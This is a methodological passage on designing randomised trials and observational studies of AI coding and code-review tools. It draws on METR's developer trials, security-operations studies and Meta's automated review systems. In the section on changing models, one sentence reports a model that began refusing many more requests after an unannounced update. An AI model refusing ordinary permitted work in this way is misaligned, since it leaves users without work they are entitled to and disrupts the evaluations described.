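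| Summary | Adjusted for forecasts | Unadjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Typical proportional change (geometric mean) | 19% | 23% |
| Change in average time | 24% | 34% |

One row measures the geometric mean change in time per task, and the other measures the change in total time. Suppose AI cuts one task from 1 hour to 30 minutes but lengthens another from 4 hours to 8. The first task takes half as long and the second twice as long, so the geometric mean shows no change. But the total rises from 5 hours to 8.5, a 70% increase. A manager who pays for the hours needs to know the change in the total. In METR's data, the gap between 19% and 24% arises mainly because times varied more when developers could use AI.

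The columns differ because the issues done with AI happened to be harder. Their average forecast was 116 minutes, compared with 106 for the others, and the adjusted figures correct for this. The plan should specify which summary to use, because an experimenter who chooses after seeing the results can pick the most convenient one.

The evidence for a slowdown is also weaker than the original interval suggests. Using a method designed for small numbers of participants, Lijo obtained an interval from 0.2% faster to 41.6% slower. A trial with this design would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 25%. Detecting a 10% effect would take about 1,350 issues and proportionally more developers.

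Lijo also calculated that AI could have saved time on between 3% and 82% of the issues. The range is wide because each issue was done either with AI or without it, so the data don't show how long it would have taken the other way. Suppose that half of tasks take 1 hour with AI and half take 3, while without AI half take 2 hours and half take 4. AI saves time on every task if the 1-hour tasks are the ones that take 2 hours without it, but on only half if they are the ones that take 4, because the 3-hour tasks would then take 2 hours without AI.

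The same uncertainty applies to missed defects. If reviewers miss 20% of defects without AI and 15% with it, AI might have helped them catch an extra 5% and caused no new misses. It might also have helped them catch the whole 20% and caused them to miss a different 15%. A company would want to know about these new misses, because its other safeguards might not catch them either. Reporting results by type of defect can partly show whether they occurred.

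### Missing people and missing tasks

The second trial began in August 2025, when coding agents, which carry out whole tasks by themselves, were becoming common. According to METR (2026), it included ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

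METR considers these estimates unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One reported avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably led more developers to refuse.

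Withholding a task before the coin flip, unlike abandoning it afterwards, keeps the two arms comparable, but the result applies only to the tasks that developers submit. For example, if AI cuts the time taken by 5% on 60 tasks and by 50% on another 40 of the same length, the average saving is 23%. If developers withhold those 40 tasks, even a perfect trial will measure a saving of only 5%.

When developers abandon tasks after random assignment, the arms are no longer comparable. Suppose each arm has eight tasks that take 2 hours without AI and two that take 10 hours, and AI shortens every task by a quarter. If developers finish every task, the average is 3.6 hours without AI and 2.7 hours with it. If they abandon the two long tasks only in the arm without AI, the average there falls to 2 hours, and AI appears to make tasks take 35% longer. In METR's second trial, some developers were less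 likely to finish tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

METR concludes that the estimates probably understate how much AI speeds developers up, though it calls the data very weak evidence about the size of the speedup. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) uses the public data to estimate how large the bias could be. The overall speedup was 6%, but it was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour. If half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing from the data, and AI would have helped them about as much as it did in the most favourable observed cases, the overall speedup would be roughly 20%. TFD acknowledges that this is a guess about work nobody observed, and deliberately chose assumptions that favour a large effect.

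For missed defects, even the direction of the bias is hard to predict, because people who refuse to work without AI may include both those it helps most and those who trust it too much. A company can at least prevent them from choosing which tasks enter the trial. In a security centre, the software can enter every eligible alert as it arrives and assign it to an arm. The analysis should then count every assigned alert, including those an analyst passed to a colleague.

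If some results are still missing, the experimenter can calculate the best and worst cases. Suppose each arm has 100 defective code changes. Reviewers with AI check all 100 and miss 15. Those without AI complete only 90 reviews and miss 18. They might have missed anywhere from none to all of the other ten, so the miss rate without AI is between 18% and 28%, and the benefit of AI is between 3 and 13 percentage points.

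Agents also make it harder to measure how long a task takes. Some developers in METR's second trial worked on another task while an agent was busy. If a developer spends five minutes giving instructions and an hour on something else, it's unclear whether the first task took five minutes or 65. Working this way can also affect a study of quality, because a reviewer who keeps checking on an agent may read the next change less carefully, even if that change was randomly assigned to the arm without AI.

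METR is considering three other kinds of randomised trial. More people might follow their assignments in short, intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. Fixed tasks would stop developers from choosing what to submit and let a study of quality use planted defects, but the work would be somewhat less realistic. Assigning each developer to one condition for all their tasks would remove much of the incentive to withhold particular tasks, but even more people might refuse to join, and the estimate would be less precise. METR also plans to use non-randomised methods, including records of AI use, better questionnaires and tests of agents working alone.

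### When people don't follow their assignment

Some people in the AI arm will ignore the tool, and some in the control arm will use AI anyway. The intention-to-treat effect is the difference in outcomes between the arms as assigned, whatever people did. It preserves the randomized comparison, and it is close to what a manager wants to know before making a tool available. But if half the people ignore the tool, the intention-to-treat effect may hide most of the benefit or harm to those who use it.

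Suppose that a trial assigns 100 code reviewers to each arm. In the AI arm 70% use AI, and in the control arm 20% do. The miss rate is 14% in the AI arm and 19% in the control arm, so the intention-to-treat effect is a reduction of five percentage points. These invented figures could come from three groups of reviewers:

| Reviewers | Share of each arm | Miss rate in the AI arm | Miss rate in the control arm |
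|---|---|---|---|
| Always use AI | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| Use AI only if assigned to it | 50% | 10% | 20% |
| Never use AI | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| All | 100% | 14% | 19% |

The assignment changes the behaviour of only the middle group, known as compliers. They make up half of each arm, so a ten-point effect on them produces a five-point difference overall. The experimenter can't identify every complier but can calculate the average effect on them:

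$$\frac{\text{difference in miss rates}}{\text{difference in AI use}}=\frac{5}{0.70-0.20}=10\text{ percentage points}.$$

In this example, comparing users with non-users gives the wrong answer because the weakest reviewers always used AI and some of the best never did. Users missed 18.9% of defects and non-users missed 14.5%, which makes AI look harmful. Excluding everyone who broke the rules doesn't solve the problem either. The remaining reviewers missed 15.7% in the AI arm and 16.3% in the control arm, so the benefit almost disappears.

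The calculation for compliers depends on these assumptions:

- Chance alone decides who is assigned to which arm.
- The assignment affects misses only by changing whether people use AI. This fails if reviewers who ignore the tool become less careful because they assume it will catch whatever they overlook.
- Nobody does the opposite of what they are assigned to do, using AI only when told not to.
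- The assignment makes a substantial difference to AI use. If use differed by only five points, the calculation would multiply every small error by 20.
- One person's assignment does not affect another person's results.

Even when these conditions hold, the result doesn't measure the effect on people who always or never use AI. It is also less precise. If the interval for the five-point effect runs from 1 to 9 points, the interval for compliers runs from about 2 to 18.

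The estimated effect of using the AI also depends on how "use" is defined. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends intention-to-treat as the main analysis and the effect on compliers as a check. It suggests defining compliance as, for example, using the assigned tool on more than 80% of tasks. A strict threshold like this can exaggerate the effect, because people below it may also have benefited from the AI, and the calculation attributes their gains to the people above it. If 70% of the AI arm used the tool to some extent but only 50% passed the threshold, the difference in use would shrink to 30 points and the estimated effect would grow to almost 17.

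In screen recordings from METR's first trial, developers used AI on about 84% of the issues where it was allowed and on 3 of 54 where it was not. Dividing the 19% slowdown (on a logarithmic scale) by the difference between these rates gives a slowdown of roughly 25% on the issues where the coin flip determined whether developers used AI. However, the 84% excludes AI autocomplete, which developers used on the vast majority of the issues where AI was allowed, so autocomplete could have affected the times even on issues counted as done without AI.

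### Contamination and colleagues

AI can reach the control arm through contamination, when people there use a forbidden tool themselves, or through spillover from colleagues. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected more cheating than in a drug trial, where people in the control group usually can't get the drug. The interviewees suggested several precautions:

- Monitor AI use in the control group, and remove people who break the rules.
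- Hold an amnesty after the study, when participants can admit to using AI without penalty.
- Recruit people from different places or schedule the groups at different times, so that they don't meet.
- Provide restricted laptops or block AI websites on the network.
- Reward people for following their assignment.

Researchers can use monitoring and amnesties to find out how many people in each arm used AI. But they should keep the rule-breakers' results in the main analysis, because removing them can bias the comparison, as the example showed. Rewards for good performance make the work more realistic, but they can also tempt people in the control group to cheat by using AI.

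Blocking websites is practical in a laboratory but difficult in a company where search engines and office software include AI. METR's first trial allowed ordinary search engines in the no-AI control arm, even though some use AI in the background. This is another reason to list exactly which tools are allowed in the control arm.

Live work also passes from one person to the next. Suppose a reviewer without AI misses a defect, but a colleague with AI finds it an hour later. If the trial counts only defects in the released program, the colleague's discovery will improve the unaided reviewer's score. The review software should therefore save each reviewer's decision before showing them anyone else's comments. The company can still use the comments to fix the program.

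### Uneven skill and changing models

The effect of a tool depends on how well people use it. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues said that a novice might gain little from AI at first but succeed with the same tool after six months of practice. If one arm happens to contain more skilled AI users, the comparison will be misleading. The interviewees suggested measuring skill during recruitment, balancing it when assigning people to arms, offering basic training or adjusting for skill in the analysis. However, a trial that trains everyone for a day estimates the effect of the tool plus a day's training, which is useful only to companies that will provide the same training.

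Testing skill is better than asking about experience. In METR's first trial, the one developer who reported more than 50 hours with Cursor seemed to work about 25% faster with AI. After the paper appeared, a second developer realised that they had used Cursor for over 100 hours before the study. Including that developer's tasks reduced the apparent speedup to about zero.

The AI can also change during the trial, sometimes without notice. A researcher preparing a cybersecurity study said that a model had started refusing many more requests under the same name, and that the earlier version was no longer available. If an update reaches everyone in the AI arm at once, the comparison between arms remains fair, but the result covers more than one version of the tool. When an update reaches some participants before others, people in the same arm are using different versions at the same time.

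Paskov and colleagues' interviewees wanted developers to guarantee access to a fixed version for the length of a study. Where this isn't possible, the experimenter should record the version and settings for every task and run both arms at the same time. Otherwise an update could coincide with a change in the work. A company that doesn't want to freeze a tool it normally updates every month can instead define the treatment as the current version with normal updates, and report the results before and after each major update.

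Interviewees also suggested studying the phased introductions that companies already carry out. Such an introduction is a stepped-wedge trial if the company draws lots for the order in which groups get the AI. If the company chooses the order for convenience, the analysis needs the stronger assumptions of a study without randomisation.

### What to register and report

Once the results of a live trial are in, researchers face many tempting choices, such as whether to exclude people who used AI secretly or how to treat unfinished tasks. Preregistration means publishing a dated plan before collecting any data, so that readers can see which decisions researchers made beforehand. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets out 33 guidelines for planning and reporting, which include naming a single main outcome and explaining every departure from the plan.

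For a company that wants to test an AI reviewer, the plan might contain these entries:

| Decision | Entry in the plan |
|---|---|
| People | All reviewers with at least a year on the project. The company records how many refuse, and why. |
| Tasks | Every change to the safety-related code, entered automatically |
| Assignment | One condition per reviewer for six months, balanced by a test of AI skill taken beforehand |
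| AI arm | The named tool with its normal updates, with the version recorded for each review |
| Control arm | The same review screen and other tools, with the AI features switched off |
| Main outcome | Share of serious defects missed, judged by auditors who don't know the arm |
| Main analysis | Intention-to-treat, allowing for clustering by reviewer |
| Second analysis | Effect on compliers, where "use" means opening any AI comment |
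| Unfinished reviews | Count them in the assigned arm and report the best and worst cases |
| Stopping rule | An independent person checks the audits monthly and stops the trial if the difference in serious misses exceeds a set limit |

The stopping rule is particularly important in live work because the missed defects are real. Auditors should report any serious defect for repair immediately, without telling the reviewers which arm it came from. Checking the data every month makes an alarming difference more likely to appear by chance, so the limit for stopping should be stricter than for a single test at the end.

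Under the guidelines, researchers should record harms, including over-reliance and loss of skill, with the same methods in both arms, and report even those that aren't statistically significant. Dropouts can be a sign of harm, so the report should show how many people each arm lost at every stage. It should also disclose any support from the company that makes the AI, including free access.

Another guideline is to publish anonymised data and analysis code. METR released its data, which let Lijo show that one trial supports several different headlines and let TFD examine the effect of missing tasks. Security centres will rarely be able to publish real alerts, but they could release each alert's arm, severity, difficulty rating and outcome, with codes in place of names, or let an outside analyst check the results on the centre's computers.

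The guidelines combine established practice from medicine and other fields with newer advice on AI, and nobody has yet tested whether following them produces better trials. Following them all is also a lot of work for a small team. A company that can't do so should at least specify in advance the main outcome, the handling of missing work and the intention-to-treat analysis, because those choices can most easily make a harmful tool look safe.

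## What comparisons without randomisation can show

Most companies introduce AI tools without randomly assigning their use, so their ordinary records are often the only evidence of what changed. These records can mislead even when every entry is correct. Suppose reviewers check 100 simple code changes and 100 hard ones, each with one defect. They miss 10% of the defects in simple changes and 40% in hard ones, whether or not they use AI, so the AI has no effect. If they use it on 80 of the simple changes and 20 of the hard ones, the records will show that they missed 16% of defects with AI and 34% without it.

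| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Simple changes | 8 of 80 missed (10%) | 2 of 20 missed (10%) |
| Hard changes | 8 of 20 missed (40%) | 32 of 80 missed (40%) |
| All changes | 16 of 100 missed (16%) | 34 of 100 missed (34%) |

Reviewers used the AI mainly on simple changes, so difficulty is a confounder, and it is the only reason the AI seems to halve the miss rate (16% with it, 34% without). Collecting more records wouldn't help, because a million changes in the same proportions would give the same two rates.

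### Adjustment and matching

If the company has recorded how difficult each change was, it can compare like with like. Adjustment takes the difference between reviews with and without AI at each level of difficulty $x$, then averages these differences according to how common each level is:

$$\hat\tau_{\text{adj}}=\sum_x\frac{n_x}{n}\left(\bar Y_{x,\text{AI}}-\bar Y_{x,\text{no AI}}\right).$$

In the example this gives 0.5 × (10 − 10) + 0.5 × (40 − 40) = 0, which is correct. Matching works similarly, pairing each change reviewed with AI to a similar one reviewed without it. When many characteristics matter, researchers often match on the propensity score, the estimated probability of receiving AI given all the recorded characteristics.

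Both methods assume that the records include everything that affects AI use as well as misses, and that each kind of change sometimes gets AI and sometimes doesn't. Poor records leave much of the bias in place. If the difficulty label is wrong for 20% of simple changes and 20% of hard ones, adjusting for it shrinks the false benefit only from 18 percentage points to 13.

Researchers can check the adjustment by running the same comparison on something the AI can't have affected, such as the reviewers' miss rates before the tool arrived. If the reviewers who later used AI were already missing fewer defects, the adjustment is incomplete. Researchers can also calculate how strong an unrecorded difference would have to be to explain the result. In the example, hard changes are four times as common without AI, and reviewers miss four times as many defects in them. A difference that large is plausible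 for difficulty but less plausible for something like the day of the week.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined GitHub projects for AI research and development and found that pull requests with traces of AI use were less likely to get a review than others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that it came from differences in who submitted the code rather than from AI use.

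### Before and after

A before-and-after comparison follows the same people and code, so stable differences between people or codebases cancel out. It also assumes that nothing else relevant changed in the meantime, which is a risky assumption in software development at present. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), 34% of GitHub repositories with pull requests from AI agents merged all of them without review in May 2025, but only 13% did so in February 2026. A company that bought a review tool between those dates could easily have credited the tool with an improvement that was also happening elsewhere.

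The timing of the purchase can also mislead. If a company buys an AI reviewer after an unusually bad quarter, the next quarter will probably be better even if the reviewer has no effect. Several years of earlier records would show whether there was already a trend and whether the quarter before the purchase was unusual.

*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of this type. It covers 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 open-source projects. It divides each project's history into three eras: before any generative AI reviewer, from the first review by a language model, and from the first review by an AI agent that can look up context and run tools.

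Projects that adopted AI gradually or moved quickly to agents made decisions faster in the agent era. But no combination of human and AI reviewers consistently beat human-only review on both speed and quality, and most combinations carried a higher quality risk.

The weakest assumption is that the study's measures reflect the quality of review. Zhong and colleagues counted six "review smells", warning signs such as a missing description or a change of more than 500 lines, rather than missed defects. Using an AI reviewer changes some of these counts even if it never finds a defect. A pull request has the "lack of review" smell only if no human or AI other than the author took part, so having an AI review every pull request removes this smell. It also creates the "review buddies" smell, which appears when the same reviewer, human or AI, handles at least half of an author's pull requests.

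The speed measure has a similar weakness, because it divides the days until a decision by the thousands of lines changed. A 200-line change decided in one day scores 5, while a 1,000-line change decided in two days scores 2, so the second looks more than twice as fast although it took twice as long. Zhong and colleagues found that agents tended to take part in reviews of larger changes, so some of the apparent gain in speed may come from the size of the changes. The study is good reason not to treat faster decisions as better review, but it doesn't establish that AI made reviewers miss more.

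Counting human comments wouldn't solve the problem. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* that most AI-generated pull requests on GitHub received no review, and that people who did comment were often steering an AI agent rather than assessing the code independently.

### Difference-in-differences

A comparison group can remove trends that affect everyone. Suppose the miss rate falls from 25% to 18% in teams that adopt AI, and from 22% to 19% in teams that don't. The difference-in-differences estimate is

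$$(18-25)-(19-22)=-4\text{ percentage points}.$$

The two groups may start with different miss rates, but the method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without AI the adopters' miss rate would also have fallen by three points. Researchers probe this assumption by checking whether the two groups' miss rates moved in parallel before adoption, and by repeating the analysis with a false adoption date, which should show no effect. Neither check can detect another change that happened at the same time as the AI's adoption.

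Microsoft researchers used this method in two studies of Security Copilot in working security teams. The first, *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024), is now mainly of historical interest. It compared 89 organisations that had started using Copilot with 88 that had not, matched on characteristics such as industry, country and number of security licences. In the third month after adoption, adopters resolved incidents about 30% faster relative to the comparison group (p = 0.049). The difference was not significant in the first two months.

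The researchers point out that an organisation might buy Copilot because its security team has received a larger budget, which could also pay for more analysts and training. They add that the organisations most willing to pay are probably those that benefit most, so even a correct estimate for adopters would overstate the benefit for others. The study measured only speed, not missed attacks, and its main analysis left out incidents that took more than 12 hours, which may include many of the most serious.

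The second study, *Generative AI in Live Operations* (Bono, Grana and colleagues, 2025), came closer to measuring quality. It compared 378 adopters with matched organisations. By the third month, adoption was associated with 23% fewer alerts per incident and a 68% lower probability that analysts would reopen an incident. The researchers treat reopening as a sign that the first decision was wrong.

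The 68% figure is fragile. It excludes organisations that reopened more than 80% of their incidents. Including them lowers the estimated reduction to 19%, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.137). Three other versions of the analysis gave reductions of 70% to 74%, but none of these was significant either.

Even a robust fall in reopenings could reflect worse work, because reopenings will also fall if analysts trust Copilot's summary and stop looking for problems. An independent audit of closed incidents would show whether they had been resolved correctly.

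### When people adopt at different times

Comparisons can mislead when teams adopt AI at different times. Suppose AI lowers a team's miss rate by two percentage points in the first month of use and by six in the second, and that both teams below would have stayed at 20% without it.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A, starts in month 2 | 20% | 18% | 14% |
| Team B, starts in month 3 | 20% | 20% | 18% |

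Between months 2 and 3, team B's miss rate falls by two points and team A's by four. Using team A as the comparison for team B will make it look as if AI raised team B's miss rate by two points. Standard regressions include comparisons like this in their average. Newer methods avoid them by using only people who have not yet adopted the AI as controls.

The choice of method made a large difference in the study by He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. The researchers had data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. For the main analysis they kept 451 developers who adopted AI and 113 who, according to the usage logs, never did. These are the estimated effects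 of adoption on the number of pull requests per developer:

| Method | Estimated increase |
|---|---|
| Standard regression with one adjustment for the period after the mandate | 42% |
| Standard regression with an adjustment for every calendar month | 22% |
| Callaway–Sant'Anna, a newer method | 18% (not significant) |
| Borusyak imputation, another newer method | 14% (p < 0.10) |

He and colleagues argue that the newer methods understate an effect that grows as developers use AI more. They are confident that AI increased output but not about how much. Output per developer was flat before adoption, which supports the parallel-trends assumption. The weakest assumption is that nothing else changed how developers worked when they adopted AI. The control group also used some AI, since 36 of the 113 supposed non-users had submitted at least one pull request that the company had labelled as AI-written.

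The study includes two good examples of placebo tests. The researchers tried to measure the effects of three new AI models, and also tested whether a fictitious release in August 2025 would appear to have an effect. It appeared to have as large an effect as the real releases, so they concluded that they could not separate the models' effects from the general rise in AI use.

The other test was for defects. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix within a week of merging an AI-written pull request than after merging any other pull request. This difference mostly reflects developers being busier rather than faulty code, since they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature, which a defect wouldn't cause.

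For safety, the changes in review matter more than the changes in output. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Over the same period, the share of pull requests that reversed earlier ones declined slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they can't rule out some loss of quality.

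These company-wide figures are before-and-after trends with no comparison group. The number of problems can also grow while their share stays stable. The company's number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, so if the same share contained a serious defect, 3.1 times as many serious defects would have entered the software.

### Outages and cut-offs

Sometimes an event outside the reviewers' control changes who gets AI, almost as a coin toss would. Researchers call such an event an instrumental variable. Suppose an AI service has occasional outages. Reviewers use it for 60% of reviews on normal days and 10% on outage days, when their miss rate rises from 18% to 21%. The company can estimate the effect of using the AI as it would for compliers in a randomised trial, by dividing the difference in misses by the difference in use:

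$$\frac{18-21}{0.60-0.10}=-6\text{ percentage points}.$$

Using outages to estimate the AI's effect on misses assumes that outages are unrelated to how hard the work is, and that they affect misses only by stopping people from using the AI. Reviewers may postpone hard changes until the service returns, so the company should compare the difficulty of changes on outage days and normal days. The second assumption fails if the outage also disables other tools. The company should also check that misses don't rise on outage days in a team that never uses the AI.

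If regular users have lost some skill, comparing their work during outages with their usual work will exaggerate the benefit of adopting the AI, just as switching it off in a trial would.

A cut-off rule provides another natural comparison, which researchers call a regression discontinuity design. Suppose a company gives every change a risk score from 0 to 100 and adds an AI review at 50 or above. A change that scores 49 should be almost as risky as one that scores 51, but only the second gets the AI review. If reviewers miss 20% of defects just below the cut-off and 16% just above it, the AI lowers the miss rate by about four percentage points.

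Comparing changes just above and just below the cut-off assumes that nothing else differs there. The estimate would be wrong if a score of 50 also triggered a second human review, or if authors split up their changes to stay below 50. An unusually large number of changes just below the cut-off would be a warning sign, as would a sudden difference at the cut-off in the size of changes or their authors' experience. The result applies only near the cut-off, so it reveals little about changes that score 10 or 90.

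### Two rollouts at Meta

Meta has such a score, but its published evaluation compares all the changes on either side of the cutoff. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that approves low-risk changes without the usual human review beforehand. RADAR uses a risk score, fixed rules and a language model that reads the code, and it sends the changes it doesn't approve to human reviewers. It had reviewed more than 535,000 changes. Developers reversed these changes a third as often as others, and the changes caused production incidents a fiftieth as often.

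The changes were chosen because they looked safe, so we would expect a low incident rate. The researchers give the example of a score that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The incident rate among the other 90% would be less than a thirteenth of the rate among flagged changes, no matter who reviewed them.

Safety could have declined even with a ratio of one to fifty. Suppose that, under human review, low-risk changes caused one incident per 100,000 changes and other changes caused 100 per 100,000. If automated review doubled the low-risk rate to two per 100,000, it would still be only a fiftieth of the rate for other changes. The relevant comparison is with the same low-risk changes under human review.

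Meta later relaxed the threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. The best test would have compared incidents among changes between the 25th and 50th percentiles before and after the switch. Adams and colleagues report only rates for all RADAR-reviewed changes together, so the safest quarter could mask problems among the newly eligible ones. They acknowledge that assignment wasn't random and that the mix of eligible changes may have shifted.

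A footnote seems to say that experts examined every incident and judged that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. That addresses the right question, but experts who know that a change got through review may struggle to judge what a reviewer would have noticed.

A second Meta system, ARCTIC, helps developers review their own AI-generated changes. It infers what the developer wanted, measures how far the code departs from that and points out the parts that most need attention. Eligible developers can then declare the change correct and release it without a colleague reviewing it first. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody had attributed a defect to a self-reviewed change since the launch in spring 2026. Developers reversed 0.33% of self-reviewed changes, compared with 0.17% of standard ones.

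Engineering teams opted in to early access, and authors completed the self-review for only 37% of eligible changes. They may have chosen the changes they were most confident about. The period was also short, and serious defects can take years to surface.

The sample may also be too small. At the latest count, 78 authors a week were completing the self-review, but the paper doesn't give the total number of self-reviewed changes. If there were 1,000, finding no defects would be compatible with a true defect rate of up to three per 1,000, by the rule of three. About three changes would have been reversed, against an expected two, so the apparent doubling could easily be chance. The rollout therefore can't establish whether self-review is safe or dangerous.

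### When difficulties lead to AI use

A survey taken at a single point in time may not show whether a problem began before or after people started using AI. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in July and August 2026. Those who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume of reviews than those who hadn't (p = 0.006, with a small correlation of 0.16).

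The AI might have caused the difficulty, for example by producing comments that take time to check. But people might also have turned to AI because they were already struggling to keep up. Newman and colleagues consider this second explanation plausible, based on their interviews. One developer wrote a review agent after realising that reviews could fill eight hours a day.

An invented example shows how AI could help everyone and still go with more difficulty. There are 100 developers with a heavy review load and 100 with a light one:

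| | Struggling, with AI | Struggling, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy load | 45 of 90 (50%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Light load | 3 of 30 (10%) | 14 of 70 (20%) |
| All | 48 of 120 (40%) | 20 of 80 (25%) |

AI reduces the share of people who struggle by ten percentage points at each level of load, yet a larger share of AI users than non-users struggle overall because most AI users have heavy loads. Similarly, AI could reduce defects while the teams using it still have more of them than other teams, if teams that have let serious defects through are the first to adopt it.

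Asking the same developers about their load and difficulties before and after they start using AI would help to show what came first. Adjusting for their load at the time of the survey might not help, because AI may have changed how much they review. The survey also can't show how AI affected the quality of reviews, because nobody checked what the respondents had missed. Of those who answered the question about quality, 78% thought AI had improved their reviews and 4% thought it had made them worse.

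### Questions too large for a trial

Some harms are too rare for an ordinary trial to measure. If one change in 10,000 leads to a serious incident, a trial would need about 235,000 changes in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, even if all the changes were independent. That is more than the company in He and colleagues' study produced in 28 months. A record of many companies over several years could contain that many changes.

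Few companies will withhold a useful tool from half their staff for five years, so evidence on long-term loss of skill will also have to come partly from records. So will evidence on effects on whole organisations, because a trial with 20 reviewers in each arm won't show what happens when a company cuts its review staff because everybody has AI, or when authors write three times as much code and review queues grow.

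Confounding is hardest to remove when a study compares companies that adopt AI early with those that wait, because the two groups differ in many ways. Such a study should at least use several comparison groups and state in advance what result would count against its assumptions.

### A randomised phase inside a rollout

A company can test its non-randomised method by randomising part of the rollout. Suppose it plans to give an AI reviewer to 200 teams. It picks 40 of them at random, gives the tool to a random half and asks the other half to wait three months. The remaining 160 teams start whenever they like. Auditors check a random sample of reviews from all 200 teams, without knowing who used the AI.

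The company then has two estimates for the same three months. Suppose difference-in-differences among the 160 teams puts the fall in the miss rate at nine percentage points (95% interval 6 to 12), while the randomised comparison puts it at four (0 to 8). They differ by five points (about 0 to 10), so the non-randomised method probably exaggerates the benefit. The company could look for the cause, such as better-run teams adopting first, and measure it for all the teams.

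If the two estimates agree closely, the company has more reason to trust the same method when it follows incidents over the next few years. The agreement isn't proof, though, because the check covers missed defects over three months, and different things may bias a comparison of breaches over five years. Subtracting the five points from later estimates would be justified only if the bias stayed the same. Leaving a few randomly chosen teams without AI for longer would provide another check, though METR's experience suggests that many developers would refuse.

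Automated approval is easier to check in this way, because nobody has to give up a tool. Meta's system reached 25,000 reviews a day and recently approved about 60% of eligible changes, which would be roughly 15,000 a day. Meta could have human reviewers check a random 2% of the approved changes as well, which would add about 300 reviews a day. If the reviewers didn't know that the system had already approved these changes, their findings would show how many serious defects it lets through that a person would catch. When Meta next relaxes the risk threshold, it could do so for a random half of the newly eligible changes and compare the defects that auditors find in each half.
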